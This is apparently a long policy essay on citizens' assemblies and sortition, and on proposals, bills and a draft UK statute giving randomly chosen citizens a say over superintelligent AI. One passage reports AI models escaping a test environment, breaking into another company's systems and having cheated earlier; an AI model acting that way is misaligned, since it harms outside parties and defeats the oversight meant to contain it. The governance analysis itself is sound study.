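The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks that people can have a democratic right to rule without winning an election. In a passage from her 2020 book *Open Democracy* that Clarenne quotes, she argues that lotteries express strict equality and impartiality because everyone who enters has "exactly the same chance of being chosen", whereas elections distinguish between citizens. On this view, members of an assembly chosen by lot have a right to their seats, whether or not they share a particular citizen's values, because any other citizen could have been in their place.

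Landemore adds that a lottery equalises access to power over the long term only if there is enough rotation and the population is small enough. Ostbelgien seems to qualify. She cites an estimate by Reuchamps that a resident has a 67 per cent chance of being drawn at some point in life. This figure must refer to being invited rather than serving, because with one assembly of 30 people a year, a resident's chance of serving over 65 years is about 3 per cent. Three assemblies of 50 people a year would raise it only to about one in seven. In a country with 50 million adults, a new panel of 669 every year for 60 years would give each adult about one chance in 1,250 of serving.

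The chances are not exactly equal either, because quotas favour some volunteers over others, and people who can't leave a job or a sick relative may never enter the second draw. These are faults of particular lotteries, and organisers can reduce them by paying participants and providing childcare. Elections distribute the chance of holding office far less equally.

Lafont accepts that lotteries may achieve political equality, but she objects that people who are not drawn have no control over the decisions. Landemore's argument shows that an assembly's members have as good a claim to their seats as anyone else would, but not why people outside the assembly should have to obey them. Rotation also helps little when a decision is hard to reverse, because people who were not drawn for it will not get another chance to take part in it.

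### Advice, screening and questions to voters

Lafont would keep citizens' assemblies and use them to help the rest of the public make up its mind. For example, a social movement could use an assembly to challenge an existing policy. An assembly could also explain a ballot measure to voters or examine a new technology before most people have heard of it.

Supporters of stronger powers doubt that this would have much effect. Vrydagh (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, notes that policymakers can cherry-pick a consultative body's recommendations. Fishkin warns that a body that merely informs the public may lead only to talk. In his view, the general public rarely deliberates well, so a small group's conclusions need a direct connection to political decisions. Lafont replies that parties, movements and campaigners could make political use of an assembly's recommendations. In Ostbelgien,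 the media hardly covered the assemblies' recommendations, which supports Fishkin to some extent.

Lafont will accept an assembly with some power to decide. She welcomes Ronald van Crombrugge's proposal, under which citizens would suggest measures, an assembly would examine them, and only those with majority support in the assembly would go to parliament. The assembly could stop a suggestion but not make law without parliament. The Flemish parliament voted down a bill for a citizens' assembly, which Lafont takes as a sign of how unwilling politicians are to share power.

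A referendum gives every voter a say, but voters may still defer blindly to the assembly. Lafont imagines one in which people with no opinion follow an assembly's recommendation without reading its reasons, so that a proposal wins 80 per cent of the vote instead of 65. Opponents would then face what looks like overwhelming public support, when part of it reflects trust in 100 strangers. Oregon's rules reduce this danger because its panels write a case for and against each measure, whereas reporting only that 70 per cent of a panel approved would increase it.

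### Whether the public accepts decisions by citizens' bodies

Surveys cannot settle who has the right to rule, as Lafont points out. People can consider an unjust arrangement legitimate, or a just one illegitimate. But surveys can help predict whether the losing side would accept a binding decision, and no government should introduce the power to make one without some idea of whether they would.

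People like citizens' assemblies when pollsters describe them as advisory. According to *Pew poll asks about citizen assemblies, finds widespread support* (2021), around three-quarters or more of respondents in each of four countries, including France and the United States, said it was important for their government to create them, and about four in ten said it was very important. The question described bodies that debate and make recommendations. It did not mention cost or what should happen if parliament disagreed, so respondents could agree without accepting any trade-off.

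People are less enthusiastic about binding power in experiments that make them consider specific rules. Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, ran the same experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland in 2022. They asked respondents to rate imaginary citizens' bodies that varied in features such as the number of members, the size of the majority and whether the body made recommendations or binding decisions. They then compared the ratings to estimate how much each feature mattered. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results later.

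Respondents in Ireland, Finland and the United States found citizens' bodies moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them binding power or independence from existing institutions. They also wanted safeguards such as a large membership and clear majorities. The results were almost identical in all three countries, although Ireland has held several well-known assemblies and Finns trust their politicians much more than Americans do. The reluctance is therefore unlikely to come from one country's political culture.

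Opposition to binding power could come from unfamiliarity. About half of the American respondents had never heard of citizens' bodies chosen by lot, and neither had 45 per cent of the Finns and 40 per cent of the Irish. People who had taken part in one were less opposed, as were those who distrusted politicians but trusted other citizens to make decisions. Goldberg and colleagues stress that neither group favoured binding power. Fewer than 5 per cent of respondents had taken part, and people who volunteer for an assembly may have liked the idea beforehand, so the experiment does not show that wider experience would change public opinion.

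Other surveys are more favourable. A reader's comment below *Significant support in European countries for citizen assemblies as a complement to parliament* (2021) puts support for binding recommendations at 55 per cent in France, the lowest figure among the four countries polled. A comment is weak evidence, but a majority would not be surprising, because a direct question about binding recommendations does not make people weigh them against other arrangements. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the political scientist James Pow found that people in Northern Ireland considered randomly selected bodies as legitimate as bodies of elected citizens.

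Support also depends on what people expect to get. *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey that asked 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries to rate, from 0 to 10, the idea of letting randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians. The idea was most popular among people with less education, little confidence in their own political ability and a dislike of elites, which is encouraging for those who hope assemblies can win back the disaffected.

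The survey also included an experiment in which Pilet and colleagues gave some respondents, chosen at random, real figures on how many people in their country supported three policies. Someone who learns that most people share her opinion can expect a randomly chosen group to decide in her favour, and support for citizens' assemblies did depend partly on such expectations. Pilet and colleagues note that such support is fragile, because people may withdraw it as soon as an assembly reaches a conclusion they dislike. The survey took place in March and early April 2020, as Covid-19 spread across Europe, so attitudes to politicians may have been unusual. But there is no obvious reason why the pandemic would make people care more about getting the decisions they want.

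People outside an assembly also care about who is in it. In a study of a citizens' body on whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland, respondents were more likely to accept the outcome if they thought the participants were like them, even after the researchers controlled for whether they liked the outcome. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* summarises the study and reports that respondents cared most about including people who shared the characteristic most relevant to the issue, here being unionist or nationalist, but also wanted the opposing side present. Lafont takes this as support for her view that general resemblance is not enough. It is also a practical argument for quotas on opinions, despite the risk that volunteers will lie about them.

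Even advisory bodies do not automatically win trust. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics*, ran survey experiments on the Citizens' Initiative Review in three American states. On average, respondents were unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust, although people of colour trusted them more than white people did, and poor people more than rich people. Germann et al. (2022), in *Scaling up*, raise the problem of how citizens react when parliament rejects an advisory body's recommendation. In a Belgian experiment that Goldberg and colleagues cite, people considered the process more legitimate when politicians adopted the recommendations. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that people may simply prefer agreement to conflict, so the result does not necessarily mean that they want citizens to have the final say.

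### Which powers survive both objections

The table shows how both objections apply to the six powers a law can give a citizens' body. The legal column covers Belgium, where the Council of State has examined the question most closely.

| Power | Legal position in Belgium | Objection on behalf of people who were not drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to convene | Doubtful if the duty falls on parliament | None |
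| Power over the agenda | No clear obstacle, if the subject is within the region's powers | None, especially if any resident can propose a subject |
| Duty to respond | Doubtful in a decree; safer but hard to enforce in parliament's rules | None; it provides public reasons |
| A bill that parliament must vote on | Probably requires a constitutional amendment | Weak, because elected members decide |
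| A question to voters | The constitution provides only for advisory regional and local votes | Weak, if voters receive arguments for and against |
| Binding power | Requires a constitutional amendment | Strong, especially for lasting minorities |

The moral objection does not rule out the first five powers, but most of them need a firmer legal basis than an ordinary statute. A constitutional amendment could provide one and would also show that elected politicians or voters had agreed to the arrangement. That agreement would resolve the legal objection to binding power but not Lafont's objection, because she thinks blind deference is undemocratic even when people consent to it.

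A temporary veto is probably the strongest power that can meet both objections. A citizens' body could block a proposal until parliament overrode the veto in a recorded vote, with published reasons, or voters approved the proposal in a referendum. The body's decision would therefore be binding but reversible. In Belgium, applying such a veto to legislation would still require a constitutional amendment. Where a constitution lets parliament set conditions for ministerial permits, an ordinary statute might be enough to apply the veto to them.

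The veto would need safeguards against both the citizens' body and the politicians. The body should be large, give its reasons and need a clear majority to block a proposal, as respondents in the three-country experiment also wanted. Overriding the veto should take more than the simple majority a government already controls, or the veto would do little more than delay the proposal. The override should be possible only after a fixed period, so that the public has time to read the body's reasons before parliament or the voters decide.

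## Proposals for citizens' bodies to decide on advanced AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify how public buy-in would be established, who would judge it, how much support would be enough, or whether the public means the citizens of one country or people everywhere.

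In 2026 several authors and organisations proposed ways for ordinary citizens to influence how companies and governments develop AI. Their plans differ in who would take part and why anyone would obey the result, but none would let citizens forbid a company to develop superintelligence.

### What polls can and cannot establish

The Future of Life Institute supported its statement with an American opinion poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because the other 95 per cent may include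 people who have no opinion or would be content with light regulation.

Some of the 64 per cent who want to wait for scientific agreement might support development once scientists agree. Others might still object, for example because they fear for their jobs. A poll taken now cannot show how large each group is. The signatories also seem to differ in how much they value the public's agreement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which does not mention the public, while Yoshua Bengio wanted people to have a much stronger say.

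Other polls also find that Americans are worried about AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, but that they disagree about who should be responsible for it. After the November 2026 congressional elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cited a finding that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

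We already know that most Americans want more caution on AI. A citizens' assembly could find out which risks people would accept in return for which benefits, and what evidence would change their minds. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier similarly writes that polls give only a broad indication of how people would judge particular proposals, in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), his introduction to an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister.

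### Landemore's global consultation

Hélène Landemore has proposed the most ambitious plan. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, June 2023) recommended random selection for governing AI. Landemore would still prefer in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly. But this would take years, so her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposed starting with something faster.

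The companies that run the largest chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months, and would report the results by region so that disagreements stay visible. People would then discuss and revise the draft in live online groups with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly. The United Nations would convene that assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text.

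Tang has described a live online deliberation in which people sat at 44 virtual tables of ten. Software displayed transcripts and summaries, reminded quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each table could pass on only ideas that all ten people could live with, which kept drastic proposals from advancing. This is an advantage on many subjects, but on superintelligence it would favour compromise over a complete ban, because one firm opponent could stop a table from passing the ban on.

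The opening consultation would be open to anyone with an account, rather than to people chosen by sortition, and people who use chatbots are probably more favourable to AI than people who avoid them. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. The comparison is not very reassuring if the decision is hard to reverse, since excluded people might get their say only after a company had built a dangerous system. However, the draft would not be a permit to build anything, and Landemore wants the later assemblies to be able to replace it.

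She also warns that AI models could distort the answers. *The Economist* compared the values of 25 models with survey responses from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some were more secular or individualist than those of any society. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft so that outsiders can see where they disagree, though she notes that a few companies would still control all the models. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels likewise criticize simulations that replace real participation with an algorithm's version of what citizens think, in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. The live groups and assemblies in Landemore's plan would guard against this, but only if they meet before governments and companies start to treat the first draft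 as final.

Landemore compares the finished constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners can cite against anyone who violates it. She adds that countries or companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. These sanctions would hurt more than a bad reputation, but only the governments and companies that control these resources could impose them, and the constitution is supposed to restrain many of them.

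### An assembly on the pace of AI, and the stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) collects reactions that show why agreement between companies might not be enough. Amodei wrote that companies in democratic countries should not slow down by more than America's lead over China. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry objected to fearmongering and "vicious competition".

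Eleven days after Amodei's essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of the most advanced AI. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang describe two connected races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials mainly argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down, so ending the international race would remove that argument.

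Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if every hunter stays at their post. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, so one leaves only after losing confidence in the others. For AI, the stag is a shared slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the temporary lead a country or company gains by racing ahead.

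Some invented numbers show why confidence matters so much. The table gives the value of each outcome to country A.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that B slows down, then slowing down is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is better when 4p is greater than p + 2, which is when p is above two-thirds. Raising A's confidence that B will slow down from 50 to 75 per cent would therefore change A's decision from racing to slowing down, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

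The result holds only if A values racing alone less than a shared slowdown. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 3p + 2, which is always more than 4p, so A would race however much it trusted B. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang believe the race is a stag hunt because a temporary lead could end in ruin for everyone, including the leader. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. But governments act on their own estimates of the danger, and a president who thinks the warnings are exaggerated may value racing alone at 5.

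A stag hunt also becomes harder as more players join. If six companies each independently have a 90 per cent chance of keeping to an agreed pace, the chance that all five of a company's rivals do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With the values in the table, a company facing those odds would race.

Landemore and Tang think rivals can trust one another only if they can verify what the others are doing and have a witness whom all of them believe. A citizens' assembly is meant to provide that witness. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access to their systems as employees have. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk limits they apply, so a rival company or foreign government has little reason to trust their findings.

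Randomly chosen citizens cannot tell from a visit to a data centre whether its computers are training a forbidden model. They would depend on evaluators to find out, and could add only an impartial judgment about whether the evidence was good enough. Governments could dispute even their impartiality. Beijing might distrust an assembly unless it had approved the Chinese members, but that approval would probably make Washington distrust the assembly.

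Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, doubts that the evidence would exist. He told Shapira in the interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. He also considers a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. If he is right about verification, the assembly would have little to confirm in the international race, but it might still be useful between American companies that let evaluators in.

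*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026), published a week before the joint essay, puts more weight on common rules. When companies rely on voluntary pledges, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival overtake it. Tang's example of a solution is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In Tang's account, investors made managers switch refrigerants only after governments had set a date. A citizens' assembly might help governments agree on such a date, but the governments would still have to make the treaty.

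### Frazier's council and the government's purchasing power

Some AI companies train their models to follow a constitution, a document of values and instructions meant to guide the model's behaviour. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that 100 Americans chosen by lot select three such constitutions. Federal contracts would then be open only to models that follow one of them.

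Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would not write constitutions themselves, but would choose from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would check the submissions for gaps and risks, and test how models trained on them behave. If AI advanced so far that a constitution became inadequate, the centre could recall the council and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace the previous choices.

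AI companies would have no legal duty to adopt any of the three constitutions. They could train their models as they liked if they gave up federal contracts, but Frazier expects few to turn down such profitable business. He also thinks many private customers would prefer models that meet the same standard. The government could enforce the standard simply by refusing to buy models that don't meet it, without taking their makers to court.

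The council's influence could still be small. If it selected the constitutions that three leading companies already used, those companies would not have to change anything. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, so companies could help teach the people who judge their documents. The council would also have no say over how powerful a model becomes. A constitution might require a superintelligent system to be honest and obedient, but it would not stop a company from building such a system.

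### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make local community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it ran workshops to develop a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies.

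Connected by Data's earlier *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlined several options for public deliberation on AI. Partners could hold local dialogues within a common framework and combine the findings in a global report, or invite people to take part through digital platforms. An expert group could also be given money to commission deliberation from existing citizens' bodies, such as a standing climate assembly that might consider AI's environmental effects. That would avoid the cost of creating a new assembly, but the existing body's members and rules might not suit a question about superintelligence.

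Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had already argued for a global citizens' assembly on AI. They noted that one was being set up, though its first subject was the climate. The Citizens' Track depends less on a single large event, because communities can begin without waiting for governments to agree. For the same reason, governments can easily ignore the communities' recommendations.

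### Where each plan stands among the six legal powers

The table compares the main features of the four plans.

| Plan | Convener | Participants | Question | Reason to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's global consultation | AI companies at first, later governments and the United Nations | Chatbot users, then online groups and citizens' assemblies | What AI should and should never do, and who should govern it | Reputation and possible exclusion from cooperation |
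| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | Independent of AI companies and national governments | People who represent humanity's diversity | How fast advanced AI should develop | Rivals' confidence that others are also holding back |
| Frazier's council | US federal government | 100 Americans chosen by lot | Which constitutions qualify a model for federal use | Access to federal contracts |
| Citizens' Track on AI | A network of organisations | Local communities and citizens worldwide | How to govern and use AI | Persuasion and reputation |

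Frazier's council would have the most legal power. Its selection would not need another body's approval, so it would have binding power over a policy question, though a narrow one. Courant found no example of such power. The council would need a legal basis in federal purchasing rules, which a later government could change.

The Citizens' Track proposes giving deliberation a regular place in international governance. Governments could do this by creating a duty to convene citizens' deliberations, but they have not. Landemore asks governments to give assemblies official status and public money, and to commit to acting on the results. Her plan would gain legal power only if countries passed laws to provide these, or let the assemblies send questions to voters. Landemore and Tang's global assembly on the pace of AI is hard to place in the ranking because it would rely on assurance between rivals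 instead of a power to coerce them.

A power to forbid development would require legislation, which would be difficult to pass in the United States even with public support. Wiblin explains that an AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI. Purchasing rules and public pressure look more attractive because they may not require a new law.

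But informal influence may weaken as AI improves. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which proposes parallel citizen juries to oversee advanced AI, draws on an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They fear that once AI can replace human workers, powerful people will have less reason to invest in everyone else, much as rulers with oil revenue can ignore their citizens. If Drago and Laine are right, citizens have a reason to obtain legal powers while governments and companies still need their work.

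### Dividing the work between citizens and specialists

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), an essay by Xiyue, proposes that citizens decide questions about values, acceptable risk and the conduct of institutions, and leave technical judgments, such as the diagnosis of incidents, to specialists. An assembly could also limit in advance what officials may do in an emergency, when there may be no time to deliberate. Afterwards, citizens could review whether the officials had acted legitimately.

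For example, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Specialists would have to find out how the models got out and whether they could do it again. Tang adds that, according to the incident report, models had cheated before, and this became public only after an outside company had been harmed. Citizens can judge whether OpenAI should have disclosed the earlier cases. They could also decide in advance that officials may halt a company's tests after such a break-in.

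The two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence* divide the work in a similar way, with scientists judging safety and the public deciding whether to proceed. In practice the questions overlap. If scientists agreed that a system had a one in 1,000 chance of escaping human control, someone would still have to decide whether that was safe enough, and scientific training gives no special authority to make that decision.

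Scientists also disagree widely about the risk. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and other experts consider such figures far too high. Citizens would have to decide how much caution this disagreement calls for, and whoever chose the experts they heard from could influence their decision. Independent experts would probably be the most acceptable choice. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted them more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards.

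A limited role also leaves officials to decide whether anyone has crossed the limits that citizens set. In Ostbelgien, politicians often accepted a recommendation in name while changing its aim, and an AI regulator could do the same with a limit it found inconvenient. The review afterwards is therefore essential to Xiyue's division of tasks, and citizens need access to the relevant records to carry it out. With superintelligence, however, the review might come too late to correct a mistake.

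### What public deliberations on AI have found

AI companies have already consulted large numbers of people. The figures below come from Landemore, who wants the companies to go further.

| Year | Organiser | Scale | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality |
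| 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for an AI model |
| 2023 | OpenAI | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to collect public views on AI |
| 2023 and 2024 | Meta | More than 1,000 people each time | Transparency, cultural sensitivity and data storage in generative AI |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope to use it for |

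The most concrete result comes from Anthropic, which trained an AI model on principles that Americans helped to write. Anthropic found that the model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. This suggests that public advice can improve a product, although Anthropic was testing its own work.

The survey of 81,000 users shows that a company can question people around the world within a week. But an AI interviewer spoke to each of them separately, so they did not deliberate, and they had all chosen to use Anthropic's product. The subjects Landemore lists do not include whether companies should develop superintelligence or how quickly. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about whether an informed public would approve of developing it.

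Some consultations have dealt with who should control AI. Tang discussed a survey of 1,000 people, before its report was finished, in remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang's impression was that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust its models for everyone without explanation, and that people wanted the company to be more accountable to its users. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression made more specific demands. They recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson's office and transparency about decisions made by algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy.

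No law required the companies to hold their consultations or follow the results, and the effects have often been short-lived. Anthropic's new constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, was written by a small internal team with help from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, complains that it fell far short of what a company with so many users could have done.

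*AI and Democratic Publics*, a critical essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI companies have helped to fund research with too narrow a view of democracy. It says that deliberation by randomly chosen groups has failed in practice, most tellingly in President Macron's experiments in France, and recommends studying the lasting groups through which citizens influence public life. The essay's criticism of citizens' assemblies is too sweeping, given the results in Paris and Ostbelgien. It fits the companies' consultations better, since they left no permanent body to check what happened next.

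Alice Siu is associate director of the Stanford centre that worked with Meta in 2022. In September 2025, after Meta had held all three of its consultation forums, Siu (2025) wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* that press reports on the company's internal rules for AI reminded her that a small group of people often decides such rules "behind closed doors".

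## What a law requiring citizens' authorization of superintelligence would contain

No country seems to require approval from randomly chosen citizens before anyone develops superintelligence, and no such requirement appears in reports on the main American and British bills of late 2026. Such a law would have to combine parts of existing laws and bills. The bills supply definitions, penalties and ways to monitor computing power, while Mongolia and Ostbelgien have tried some of the procedures. The versions compared here and the draft statute are built from these parts, and no legislator has proposed them.

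### The bills of late 2026

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The act would permanently ban superintelligence, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause work on other advanced models until the department had safety rules. After that, companies would need the department's authorization to develop such models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes a board of AI experts to advise the department but mentions no citizens' body.

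The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump remains an obstacle, since one of his executive orders rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release a new model.

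In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with a parliamentary lawyer and intends it as a first step towards an international agreement, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill. The government refused, but Figueiredo (2026) writes in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it is exploring narrower measures. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law without government support.

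An authorization law would prohibit the development of superintelligence until citizens approve it. A permanent ban would leave citizens nothing to authorize. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that once Congress had banned superintelligence, only another act of Congress could allow it. Sanders used a form similar to an authorization law in his March 2026 bill, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). In an authorization law, a vote by citizens would replace that later act of Congress.

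### Four versions compared

The table shows what would happen to a company's application for a licence to develop superintelligence under each version. "No valid answer" means that the deliberation never took place, had too few participants or missed its deadline.

| Version | Citizens answer yes | Citizens answer no | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory poll before a licence (Mongolian type) | The government must consider the application but can refuse it | The government can still grant the licence | No licence until someone holds a valid poll |
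| Permanent council that can call an assembly and demand a reasoned reply (Ostbelgien type) | Parliament must debate the recommendation | Parliament must give reasons if it lets the project go ahead | The government can grant the licence |
| Licence void without a panel's approval | The government can grant the licence | No licence | No licence |
| Licence void without approval by a panel and a referendum | The question goes to voters, who must also approve | No licence and no referendum | No licence and no referendum |

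Under the Mongolian version, a project could not go ahead without a poll, but it could go ahead even if the participants clearly rejected it. A company would therefore want the poll to take place even if it expected to lose. A government that opposed the project could block it by not funding the poll.

The Ostbelgien version has the advantage that citizens could raise the subject before any company had applied. But Ostbelgien's parliament took 16 months to adopt its final report on the sixth assembly, and a company could finish training a model in that time.

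Citizens can stop a project only if the law makes its licence void without their authorization. A panel could reasonably have the power to refuse on its own, because a refusal leaves things as they are and the company can apply again. But people who were not on the panel would have to live with the results of an approval, possibly permanently, so Lafont's objection to binding power applies fully. The draft below therefore requires approval from both a panel and a referendum.

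The procedure is designed to make it easier to refuse a licence than to get one, and AI companies would object that it favours one side.

### A draft statute for the United Kingdom

Britain is a convenient example because an ordinary act of Parliament can set conditions for a licence issued by a minister, though a later Parliament could repeal them. The main clauses might be as follows.

1. Without a licence, nobody may train an AI system with more computing power than the legal limit, keep training or running a system that has reached a listed danger level in official tests, or let AI systems do AI research without human approval of each main stage.
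2. Before a minister can grant a licence, citizens answer yes or no to one question: "Should the government allow this company to build this system, under the published conditions, until this date?"
3. A council of 24 residents chosen by lot fills in the details of the question and writes a description of the system and the conditions. The Electoral Commission checks that the text is clear. The minister and the company can comment in public but cannot change it.
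4. Five panels of 200 residents, also chosen by lot, study the application separately and vote in secret. Approval requires yes votes from 60 per cent of all 1,000 members and from a majority of the members of at least four panels.
5. If the panels approve, the question goes to a referendum. Approval requires a majority of the votes cast and yes votes from at least 40 per cent of registered voters.
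6. Twelve panel members inspect the confidential evidence and report to the others on whether the public summary of it is fair.
7. The regulator assesses the application within three months, the panels vote within the next four, and the referendum follows within another three. Without a valid yes by then, the application fails. The company may not start or continue the project in the meantime.
8. Approval expires after two years, or at once if the system reaches a higher danger level or escapes its operator's control.
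9. A licence granted without approval is void. Going ahead without a valid licence is a crime, and the courts must order the destruction of the resulting model.
10. Any registered voter can ask a court to check whether the regulator and the panels followed the procedure.

### A trigger that a regulator can measure

The law can't use the arrival of superintelligence as its trigger. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Officials could confirm that a system meets this definition only after a company had built it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal, refers to systems that can "escape human oversight", which raises the same problem.

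The American bill defines superintelligence by comparing AI with people, and its sponsors changed the comparison within weeks. Their early summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains. A system that equalled people at many tasks but surpassed them at few would meet the first definition but not the second. Billions of pounds of investment could depend on this difference, and companies would hire lawyers to contest it.

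Clause 1 therefore relies on three earlier signs of danger. Computing power is the easiest to check, because a company knows before training roughly how much it will use. The House bill sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁵ operations and lets the head of the new department adjust it every year. Leading models had probably passed that threshold by 2023, so a law aimed at superintelligence would need a higher one to avoid convening panels for ordinary products.

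Any fixed limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same results with less. If better methods cut the necessary computing power to a third each year, then after three years a company would need only about 4 × 10²³ operations to achieve what once took 10²⁵. The minister should be able to lower the limit quickly but should need a vote in both Houses to raise it. Otherwise a government could make the law ineffective by raising the limit whenever a company approached it.

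Official tests can detect a dangerous system even if it used little computing power. ControlAI's draft lists four skills to watch for: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The draft covers a system that can do these things without meaningful human direction. Tests come late, though, because the regulator can test only a system that already exists in some form.

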